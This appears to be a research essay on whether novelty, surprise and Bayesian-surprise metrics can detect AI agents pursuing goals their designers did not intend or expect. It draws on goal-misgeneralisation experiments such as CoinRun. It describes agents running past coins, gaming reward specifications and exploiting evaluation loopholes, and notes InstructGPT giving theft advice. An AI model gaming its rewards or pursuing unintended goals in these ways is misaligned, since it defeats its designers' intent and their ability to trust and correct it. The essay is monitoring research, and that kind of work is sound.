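# Using novelty, surprise and value metrics to detect AI goals that designers did not expect

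## Agents, goals and what their designers expect

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs which write, compose, draw or invent. Open-ended evolution, a field within artificial life, studies whether simulated worlds in which populations vary and reproduce can keep producing new things indefinitely. Both fields have developed ways to measure how new, how unexpected and how good a product is. People who train AI agents worry that an agent will turn out to be pursuing a goal nobody planned for. Since discovering such a goal would be a surprise, measures of surprise seem a natural way to detect it, but whether they work depends on what the surprise is about.

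Many of these measures go back to three criteria. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new to the person who has it or new in all of history. It may be surprising because it was unlikely, because it fits a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed, or because it had seemed impossible. Boden declines to count the meanings of "valuable" because values change with period and culture. An older definition, which *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) calls the standard one, includes only novelty and value. The survey also reports a dissenting view that creativity requires intention, so someone who knocks over some paint and happens to produce a beautiful canvas has not been creative. Boden's three criteria judge the product and leave out intention. That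 is convenient for rating pictures, but a designer worried about an agent's goals needs to know about something very like intention.

### Agents, rewards and goals

An agent is a system that observes its situation and takes an action, which leads to a new situation. Its policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions from one run. In reinforcement learning, the designers (the people who specify, train and deploy the agent) write a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which assigns a number, the reward, to each step from a situation $s$, by an action $a$, to a new situation $s'$. Training then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

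An agent's goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that predicts how the agent will behave when circumstances change. It describes the trained agent, whereas the reward function is part of the training process, and the two are not guaranteed to match.

An agent can be described as having goals even if nothing inside it resembles a wish. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires the "intentional stance", and many AI researchers ascribe goals on this basis. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), for example, ascribes goals wherever doing so is a useful description. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well, without requiring the agent to represent the task internally. People disagree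 about how much this usefulness proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats it as at least good evidence that a system really is an intentional agent, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against taking intentional-looking behaviour in language models for real intentionality. A designer who only wants to predict the agent does not need to settle this disagreement.

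Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that even the predictive notion is objective. If a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow, and its behaviour fits all of these. In a maze with no cheese, random wandering fits the cheese-seeking hypothesis as well as any other behaviour does. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. Much of that seems right, but it is less of a problem for a designer, who only needs to tell apart the candidate goals that would lead to different behaviour, not find the mouse's one true goal. Changing the maze separates some of those candidates.

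Inferring goals from behaviour is harder when nobody can list the candidate goals. An observer can safely guess that a dog wants to feed and to flee danger, and so can infer its beliefs from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so its behaviour can be interpreted in a great many ways.

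### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration that an agent's goal can differ from its reward comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else gave any reward. (*CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, adds that a level also ends when the agent hits lava or a monster, or after 1,000 time steps.) The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, a variety meant to stop it from relying on memorised moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

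The researchers then moved the coin, so that in the test levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's score. The agent had apparently collected coins only by accident.

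The goals "go to the wall" and "go right" would both explain this behaviour. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which favours "go right". However, the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward, produced its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin.

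Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The paper also gives a formal test, which compares two probabilities for the trajectories $\tau$ that a policy produces in the changed environment. The first, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, is their probability if they come from some reward-seeking agent. The second, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, is their probability if they come from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without seeking reward. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward while $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average.

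In a small grid world, walking competently to the square where the goal used to be scored a 0.9999 probability of being the work of an agent, as did walking to the correct square. Wandering lost scored 0.0674. The comparison of probabilities therefore detects purposeful behaviour, but not whether the purpose is the wrong one. Only the low reward shows that, and the designers have to supply the reward measure.

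Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But someone first has to think of moving the coin, and a richer environment has many features that stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since studied the matter more systematically. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross; most of the agents then had a second round of training on another object. For the test, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 276 pairings with 100 episodes apiece. Nothing in the training had settled how an agent should choose, and it might have chosen haphazardly. Instead, one score $s$ per object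 went a long way. With the chance of preferring object A to object B set at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back from the fitting. This is a ranking of outcomes that predicts behaviour in new circumstances, so in these agents at least the definition of a goal given above has something to describe. Preferences from the first round of training also survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. A designer who knows only the last stage of an agent's training will therefore predict some of its choices badly.

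These experiments all took place in toy worlds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree that arguments for catastrophe require, and that many cases depend on very simple systems. That is a fair description of the coin and maze experiments, but their simplicity also let the researchers change one thing at a time and see which candidate goal still explained the agent's behaviour. This is seldom possible with real incidents, which are discussed later.

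### Misgeneralised goals and gamed specifications

If the CoinRun designers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level, assuming it would pick up the coin on the way, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned full reward. Its behaviour would look the same as the real agent's, but the fault would lie in the reward function. This is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the reward function as written without doing what its designers intended.

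Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation using three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they write down, and the revealed objective that best describes what the agent does. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives. In goal misgeneralisation, the design objective may be faultless, and the gap is between it and the revealed objective. Langosco and colleagues give a rough practical check in a footnote. An agent that games its specification scores well on the reward function, while one that has misgeneralised scores poorly. A designer who watches only the reward therefore has some chance of noticing goal misgeneralisation but almost none of noticing specification gaming.

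The check needs a definite reward function, which may not exist for language models. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to "be informative" from innocuous questions and applied that to harmful ones, which would be misgeneralisation. But the raters were told to prioritise helpfulness during training, so they may have preferred such answers. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

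Later systems have made both faults harder to catch. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training on feedback may reward agents for appearing correct instead of finishing the work, and that a small error in the learned objective can affect many actions over a long trajectory before anyone detects it. One remedy is to have a second model grade each step of the agent's reasoning. This helps with steps that can be checked locally, mostly in mathematics, but nobody has shown that it exposes an agent pursuing the wrong objective across a whole run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

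### Intended and expected

A goal can be unintended without being unexpected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the familiar example of a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house, and who goes on pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He foresees the poisoning but does not intend it. Designers can be in the same position towards an agent's goal, because they have both a wish and a prediction about what it will pursue, and the goal can match either one without matching the other.

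When training goes well, an agent usually does what its designers both wanted and predicted. Shah and colleagues built a grid world with apples to collect, monsters to avoid, and shields that destroy a monster on contact. When the training episodes were as long as the test episodes, the agents collected shields while monsters were present and concentrated on apples once the monsters were gone. The designers wanted this behaviour, and few people would have predicted otherwise.

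An agent can surprise its designer even by learning the intended goal. In their version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues also trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The agent learned to go for the coin wherever it was, though a designer who had seen the original failure might reasonably have predicted that it would head for the last fifth and ignore coins elsewhere.

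Designers sometimes expect an unintended goal. In a maze game called Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens and needs a key for each. Langosco and colleagues trained it where chests outnumbered keys two to one, then tested it where keys outnumbered chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Matthew Barnett had proposed this environment in 2019 to show this kind of error. CoinRun is arguably another example, if the designers are the people who ran the experiment, because they moved the coin to produce the failure. A surprise metric based on their predictions would have stayed near zero while the agent ran past the coin.

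Goals that are both unintended and unexpected are rarer in the literature, because researchers mostly publish demonstrations they set out to build. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes one that the researchers did not design. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert partner showed it that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and accumulated negative reward, which it could observe.

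Not every unexpected goal does damage. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, each starting with requests for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?" and, after the user replied, "8". The researchers had set this case up by hand, but a designer who wrote the same examples in good faith would probably not have expected the model to need at least one question before every answer. The extra question takes only a moment of the user's time, but an alarm that responds to unexpectedness would still go off.

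### The shortcut run and the wall run

Two imaginary test runs on a single CoinRun level illustrate the problem. The level is a grid with the coin at (2,5) and the end wall at (9,5), where the first number counts squares from the left and the second gives the row. The designer trained the agent to fetch coins and expects it to fetch this one by some ordinary route.

In the *shortcut run*, the agent reaches the coin at (2,5) by a route nobody thought possible. In the *wall run*, it makes moves the designer has seen many times, passes the coin without taking it, and stops at the wall at (9,5).

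Both runs would surprise the designer. The shortcut run is a *capability surprise*: the designer learns that the agent can do something they did not expect it to be able to do. The wall run is a *goal surprise*: the designer learns that the agent is pursuing something they did not expect it to pursue. These are working labels. Stating the distinction exactly requires probabilities, and the labels alone are not enough to recognise either case from a recording. The wall run is harder to interpret. An agent that always heads right would stop at (9,5), and an agent that heads for walls would too. An agent that fetches coins might also stop there if it failed to detect this one.

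## Novelty as distance from past behaviour

The simplest way to make the shortcut run or the wall run stand out is to measure how much it differs from earlier runs. Evolutionary computation, which improves programs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the better ones, has a standard method for this called novelty search. Lehman and Stanley (2008) first described it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, and their longer *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) sets it out in full. They wanted a better way to find solutions rather than a way to detect unexpected behaviour. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates that come closest to an objective, which can lead it into dead ends, whereas novelty search keeps those whose behaviour differs most from what came before.

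### Scoring a run

Someone first has to choose a behaviour description, a list of numbers that stands for a whole run. In Lehman and Stanley's main experiment, a simulated robot drove around a maze for a fixed time, and its description was the position where it ended up, whatever route it had taken. The algorithm keeps an archive of descriptions of past runs that were novel when they happened. To score a new run $x$, it finds the $k$ descriptions nearest to $x$ in the archive and the current population, and averages their distances:

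$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, and dist is a measure of difference chosen to suit the domain. The score rises with a run's distance from its nearest neighbours, so a run that resembles many others scores low. If the score exceeds a threshold, the run joins the archive. Experimenters choose $k$ by trial and error. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, in *Surprise Search*, used 15 when they repeated the maze experiment.

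In 39 of 40 trials on the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the target. Selecting robots for closeness to the target succeeded in 3 trials.

For the two CoinRun runs, suppose the archive holds 20 earlier runs on the same level, all of which ended at the coin at (2,5). Take end position as the description and straight-line distance as the measure. The shortcut run also ended at (2,5), so its neighbours are all at distance 0 and it scores 0. The wall run ended at (9,5), seven squares from every earlier run, and scores 7. (Lehman and Stanley squared their distances, which would make this 49 but leave the order alone.)

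The same runs can also be described by (jumps, steps). Suppose the ordinary route to the coin is winding, so that each earlier run took no jumps and 12 steps, and the wall run happened to do the same. These runs are all at (0,12). The shortcut run, with five jumps and four steps, is at (5,4). Its distance from the others is $\sqrt{5^2 + 8^2} = \sqrt{89}$, or about 9.4, and the wall run scores 0.

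So end position detects only the goal surprise, and (jumps, steps) detects only the capability surprise. Joining the two descriptions into one list of four numbers makes both runs stand out, with scores of 7 for the wall run and about 9.4 for the shortcut run, but a high score no longer shows which kind of surprise occurred. The ranking also depends on the units. If the designer counts steps in tens, the shortcut run's score drops to about 5.1, below the wall run's.

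The example also favours end position, because all the archived runs ended at a coin well away from the wall. In the real CoinRun experiment, the coin was always at the far right during training, so every run in an archive of successful training runs would end there. An agent that ran past the relocated coin to the end of the level would look ordinary, and one that stopped at the coin, as its designers wanted, would look novel. Describing runs by their final distance from the coin would fix this, but a designer who thinks of that feature already suspects that the agent might not be pursuing coins.

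Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of behaviour description affects the search. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid, so that nearby endings counted as identical, did little harm unless the cells were very large. But when they described each robot only by how close it ended to the target, success fell to 11 trials in 40, because robots in quite different places could be equally far away. Designers who monitor only an agent's reward have the same problem. They cannot distinguish a CoinRun agent that falls into lava from one that runs past the coin, because both earn nothing.

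### Repetition and drift

The archive also causes a problem, because each run added to it can lower the scores of later runs like it. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the wall run enters the archive after scoring 7. The next run that ends at the wall has one neighbour at distance 0 and two at distance 7, so it scores about 4.7. If each run enters the archive, the third scores 2.3 and the fourth scores 0. This helps a search avoid repeating itself, but it is a defect in a detector, since an agent with an unexpected goal will tend to pursue it repeatedly. A designer could restrict the archive to runs that somebody has checked, though that would take a lot of checking.

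Aimless behaviour can also keep scoring as new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's walls, robots could drive out into empty space, where a slightly different heading always led somewhere no robot had been. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 trials out of 100. In *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity*, Canaan, Menzel and colleagues (2018) give the example of a "poem generator" that produces long strings of random characters, which are highly novel but are not poems.

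### Letting language models judge what is new

Hand-picked features work for a maze, but nobody can list in advance the features of everything a language model might do. Researchers usually use text embeddings instead. A neural network converts each passage into a long list of numbers, placing passages with similar meanings close together, and the same distance formula then applies. Because two passages can be far apart for uninteresting reasons, some systems also use a language model to judge whether the difference is interesting.

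Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a system of this kind. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which may be the same model. The archive of tasks starts with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. In each round the scientist receives a sample of archived tasks and writes a new one as a short program with instructions and a scoring rule. It has several chances to correct the program. The system embeds a summary of the new task and finds its five nearest neighbours. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compares the task with these neighbours and judges whether it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each task five times, and the system counts the task as solved if at least three attempts succeed.

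After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, the archive held 1,330 tasks in 25 clusters, ranging from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. The experiment cost about $450. Human raters judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring agreed with their verdicts on the answers at an F1 of 0.86 (F1 combines precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives found; 1 is perfect). The scoring was biased towards passing wrong answers and was less reliable on very difficult tasks. Oddly, GPT-4o solved a version of Einstein's riddle with 17 clues, but when told to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and change "dog" to "cat", it failed to change "dog".

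All of these surprises concern capability. The archive records tasks and whether the subject managed them, but not which outcome the subject would bring about if it had a choice. If a subject could do a task but was aiming at something else, the archive would record a failure, just as it would if the subject lacked the ability. Each task is also a single exchange of text, which leaves no room for the long sequences of actions that usually reveal a goal. Lu and colleagues suggest that the method could find ways around a model's safeguards before release, which would be useful but would still be a discovery about what the model can do.

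The results also depend on which model proposes the tasks. When the researchers made Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist and left GPT-4o unchanged as the subject and the judge of novelty, the system kept 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, including more on invented languages and quantum-inspired biology.

### Measuring novelty in working agents

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to agents that act over many steps. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied agents that built machine-learning programs for ten tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. They divided each run into episodes, each one complete attempt at a solution, and used two reference sets: the agent's own earlier episodes, and between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions per task. The two sets follow Boden's distinction between ideas new to their originator and ideas new in history.

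As GPT-5 settled into refining one approach, its episodes became less novel relative to its own past but further from the human solutions. On a scale from 0 to 4, its novelty relative to the human solutions averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for gold-medal solutions. Only about 21% of its runs performed well enough for any medal.

To check that the agents were not merely being strange, Bhushan and colleagues took programs that agents had written for one competition and scored them as entries in another, where they averaged 2.39. The researchers conclude that the agents' lower scores on their own tasks reflect real exploration of the problem, which seems fair. The result is also mildly encouraging for a detector, since competent work towards the wrong goal got the highest score. But the swapped tasks involved different kinds of data, such as images instead of tables, so the mismatch was about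 as large as it could be. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might write nearly the same program as one with the right goal.

The other study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), examined Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people configure and steer them. It collected 13.5 million posts and comments from the first half of 2026 and analysed 30,076 agents that posted regularly. It measured how varied each agent's own output was in a given week, and how far each of its posts lay from the five most similar posts by other agents. The second measure is the novelty formula with $k = 5$. Over the weeks, agents generally became more repetitive and, to a lesser degree, more like one another. Still, 12.7% of them ranked in the top fifth on both measures.

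Users' preferences seem to be at least part of the explanation. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53. When asked which qualities they used to judge their agent's development, 68.6% of those with more varied agents chose originality, compared with 38.9% of the rest. One user, whose agent was "always responding to the same stuff" about food affordability, expanded its scope to include finance. Another, who had a less varied agent, valued consistency because it avoided unpleasant surprises. The samples are small, and an observational study cannot show that users' wishes caused the difference. But the findings suggest a problem with using novelty to detect an agent's own goals, because this method would probably have flagged many agents that were doing what their users wanted.

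### Whether embedding distance measures novelty

Embedding distances can reflect more than differences in meaning. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) notes that they can confuse content with style, and Lai and colleagues warn that theirs also reflect topic, genre and length. To try to avoid this, *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by AI agents, uses a model to summarise every solution in a standard form before comparing them, and checks the resulting distances against human judgements. The summaries should remove some differences of style, but they also make the content of the behaviour description depend on the summarising model.

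Automatic novelty scores agree with human judgements to different degrees depending on what people are asked to judge. Bhushan and colleagues had three annotators grade 300 episodes by how far each departed from the agent's earlier attempts, then compared the grades with automatic scores by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A GPT-5 judge scored 0.73, distance to the nearest earlier episode 0.64, and average distance to all earlier episodes 0.50. A fourth method, which measured how hard it was to insert the episode into a graph of similar ones, scored −0.33, although it used the same embeddings.

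Stories are harder to evaluate automatically. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. Most correlations between the ratings and the automatic metrics fell between −0.2 and 0.2. A language-model judge did no better on surprise, where its scores for the human-written stories had a rank correlation of 0.01 with people's. The embedding metric in this study measured variety within a single story, not distance from an archive, so the result bears only indirectly on novelty search. It suggests that a metric that works on one kind of material may not work on another. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, after testing creativity metrics across several domains.

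Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) looked at papers that reviewers for a machine-learning conference had agreed were high or low in technical novelty. These groups matched the accept and reject decisions 93.5% of the time, so the reviewers' novelty scores were hard to separate from their opinion of a paper's quality. Liu and Zhai instead changed the pool of earlier papers and checked whether each metric moved in the right direction. The best embedding metric, which uses distance to the single nearest neighbour, fell almost every time they added a copy or paraphrase of the paper. When they planted a quarter of the paper's claims in the pool, each in a different earlier paper, the score fell only 66% of the time. A detector could likewise give a high novelty score to a run assembled from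 pieces of many earlier runs.

They also examined 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty and named the earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the nearest-neighbour score in only 25% of cases, because another paper was usually nearer. Using about 20 neighbours would have included the named work in more than half of the cases.

Novelty scores can also depend on when the comparison material was written. Papers scored slightly higher on the nearest-neighbour metric when compared with later papers than with the most recent earlier ones, although later work may have absorbed their ideas and should make them look less novel. Liu and Zhai suspect that the metric responds weakly to the era of the comparison papers, since language drifts in both directions from any date. Comparisons with an agent's past records could be affected in the same way. On Moltbook, the distance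 between agents' posts and a sample of human posts from Reddit grew slightly with calendar time, whatever the age of the agent, so part of an agent's apparent change in behaviour may be a change across all agents.

Novelty metrics that agree on average can still differ on a single run, and a detector has to assess single runs. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between a language-model judge and an embedding metric for average novelty across experimental conditions. The two measures agreed much less on which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most novel.

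*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested outlier detection on the trajectories of language-model agents. Averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a run and looking for outliers gave an F1 of at most 0.69, because the average hides one odd step among many normal ones. Comparing the run with its assigned task raised F1 to about 0.82, and a model that also used the order of steps reached 0.92. The largest single gain therefore came from information about the run's purpose, which distance from past behaviour leaves out. Most of the anomalies were normal runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three steps that did not belong. The wall run has no such steps and differs only in its destination.

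A run can also be far from everything in the archive and still be what the designer predicted. Canaan and colleagues illustrate this with the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9). The point (10,100) is far from all of them, but anyone who noticed that the second number is the square of the first would expect it. Similarly, if a coin-fetching agent is given a coin twice as far away as any before, it will finish somewhere new, as the designer would expect. Gravina and colleagues define novelty as difference from earlier solutions and surprise as difference from the expected one. Measuring surprise therefore requires a record of what the designer expected.

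## Surprise as a failed prediction by the designer

A run can be familiar and still surprise the designer. Early in training, a CoinRun agent often does nothing, so an archive that covers early training contains many such runs. If the trained agent also did nothing, its novelty score would be low, but the designer would be surprised because they expected the trained agent to fetch the coin.

In computational creativity, Kazjon Grace, Mary Lou Maher and colleagues treat surprise as the violation of an expectation. In their view, novelty and value miss the part that time plays, since people build expectations from what came before and revise them as more arrives. Gravina and colleagues turned this idea into surprise search, a counterpart to novelty search. In each generation, the algorithm predicts how the robots will behave and then favours those that depart from the prediction. They write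 the predictions as $p = m(h,k)$, where $h$ is the amount of history used, $k$ is the number of groups into which the population is divided, and $m$ is the predictive model, which can be as simple as a straight line. The surprise score of robot $i$ is its average distance from the $n$ nearest predictions:

$$s(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_s(i, p_{i,j})$$

Suppose the robots in a corridor ended up at position 2 on average in one generation and at position 4 in the next. Extending that trend in a straight line predicts position 6 for the following generation. A robot that stops at 6 scores 0 for surprise, although no robot has been there before, and one that goes back to 2 scores 4. Gravina and colleagues compare novelty to position and surprise to velocity. In the two mazes that Lehman and Stanley had used, surprise search succeeded more often than novelty search and was faster on average.

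The formula for surprise is nearly the same as the one for novelty, but it compares behaviour with predictions instead of past runs. The predictions come from extending a line through past behaviour, without considering what the robots are for. If a CoinRun agent drifted a little closer to the wall with each round of training, the line would predict that it reaches the wall, so doing so would score low on surprise.

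### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

If the observer can give probabilities, there is a simpler measure. The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave it:

$$I(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits, the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and an event with probability 0.001 has about 10 bits. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so surprisal can be calculated with almost no extra computation. For example, a model would assign high surprisal to "Tokyo" as the name of the French capital (*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, 2026). Calling a model "surprised" here refers to this number and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

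Surprisal is high for anything improbable, whether or not it matters. If an agent chooses between two equally likely moves 100 times, every possible run has a surprisal of 100 bits. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed measuring instead how far an observation changes the observer's mind. The observer starts with a probability $P(M)$ for each of several hypotheses $M$, and Bayes' theorem turns these into new probabilities $P(M \mid D)$ after the data $D$. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, of the new beliefs from the old:

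$$S(D) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

(Itti and Baldi use an integral, which becomes this sum when the hypotheses form a list. They call a doubling of belief in one hypothesis a "wow".)

Suppose that before the wall run, the designer is 90% sure that the agent fetches coins and thinks there is a 10% chance that it heads for walls. A coin-fetching agent might still end at the wall 5% of the time because it fails to detect the coin, while a wall-seeking agent would end there 95% of the time. The designer's overall probability for the wall run is then 0.14, which gives a surprisal of 2.8 bits. Seeing the run raises the probability that the agent heads for walls from 10% to 68%, and the Bayesian surprise is 1.4 bits.

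Now suppose the agent pauses for exactly 17 steps before setting off, which has a 1% chance under either hypothesis. The surprisal is 6.6 bits, more than twice that of the wall run. The Bayesian surprise is 0, because the pause does not help us decide between the coin and wall hypotheses. Itti and Baldi regard such events as the false positives of outlier detection, since they are rare but uninformative.

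That is right as long as the true hypothesis is on the list. If the agent spends the whole run jumping on one spot, in pursuit of a goal the designer has never considered, both hypotheses might again give this a 1% chance. Surprisal would then be 6.6 bits and Bayesian surprise 0, the same as for the pause. Bayesian surprise can therefore miss the goals that nobody thought to list, which are the ones a designer most needs to know about. Listing a goal with a probability of zero does not help, because Bayes' theorem keeps it at zero whatever the agent does. A designer would do better to watch both surprisal and Bayesian surprise, and to treat high surprisal with no change of belief as either noise or a sign that the list is incomplete.

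Itti and Baldi tested Bayesian surprise by recording where eight people looked while watching video clips and comparing this with maps of the picture computed by six measures. About 72% of eye movements went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise, rising to 84% for places where all four viewers of a clip looked. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze better than the other five measures, one of which looked for outliers. Itti and Baldi computed it from low-level features such as colour and motion, so the experiment did not examine the viewers' beliefs about what anyone in the video was trying to do.

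### The noisy television

Curious agents, which earn reward for encountering things they cannot predict, have a long-known weakness called the noisy-television problem. An agent in a room with a television showing static may keep watching it, because the agent can never predict the next frame. If there are 1,000 equally likely frames, each one has a surprisal of about 10 bits, no matter how many the agent has already seen.

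Bayesian surprise largely avoids treating random noise as surprising. Itti and Baldi note that a shower of randomly coloured pixels keeps setting off simple feature detectors but soon stops being surprising. Once an observer believes that the pixels are random, another random frame doesn't change that belief. This also partly addresses the problem in the previous section, where robots kept scoring as novel by wandering off into empty space.

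AI agents produce a lot of noise. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and an agent that browses the web meets pages that nobody could have predicted in detail. The designer can reduce the noise by predicting only outcomes, such as whether the agent took the coin. But this is the same kind of choice as picking a behaviour description, and the designer can miss whatever the outcomes leave out.

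Bayesian surprise also shrinks with repetition when the discovery is real. In the example above, a second wall run would produce 0.4 bits of surprise and a third only 0.03. This is less of a problem than the shrinking novelty scores of repeated runs, because the designer's updated belief still reflects the earlier runs. After three wall runs, the probability that the agent heads for walls is above 99%. A detector should therefore use that probability to trigger an alarm and use surprise only to choose which runs to inspect.

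### What the designer can explain

Itti and Baldi stress that the same data can surprise one observer and not another, or surprise the same person on Monday and not on Tuesday. (Some definitions of open-endedness depend on an observer in the same way.) So someone has to decide whose surprise counts. Researchers in artificial life met this question in the 1990s, when they were in the habit of calling any striking behaviour in a simulation "emergent". Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions:

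- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language, L1.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language, L2.
- Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The designer and the observer may be the same person. One example is Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells. On a black cell, the ant paints the cell white and turns left; on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends forever in one direction. Nothing in the rules suggests a highway, so the ant passes the test. A wall-following robot does not pass if its programmer gave it separate routines for seeking walls and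 avoiding obstacles, since anyone who knows about both can work out what it will do.

Ronald and colleagues warn that people are "quite easily surprised", so they focus on how well the surprise survives an attempt to explain the behaviour. Surprise can also fade over the years. Simulated birds that flocked by following three steering rules were a clear case of emergence in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues suggest that the technique might no longer count as emergent because computer graphics has made it so familiar.

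Detecting unexpected goals should not require the surprise to last. In CoinRun, the reward function and the training levels belong to L1, and "it runs to the end of the level" belongs to L2. A designer who sees the agent run to the wall may be baffled for a minute and then remember that the coin was always on the right during training. The behaviour then hardly counts as emergent under the emergence test, because the surprise is gone, but the agent still has the wrong goal.

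An agent can also pass the surprise test while working well. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to neural networks that classify patterns and to robots with evolved behaviour. Both passed, because even someone who knows every connection in the network cannot fully explain its performance. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors. The robot picks up 72% of the rubbish, which delights the client, but the engineer watches its strange paths and has no idea how it succeeds. By this standard, nearly every modern AI agent is surprising all the time.

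Ronald and Sipper resolve this by distinguishing degrees of surprise. The engineer's amazement is an "unsurprising surprise", which stays within known bounds, while a "surprising surprise" falls outside them. The second kind seems much closer to what a detector needs to find. The designer of a CoinRun agent cannot predict which way it will jump but knows that it should end up at the coin, which is enough to make a run that ends at the wall stand out.

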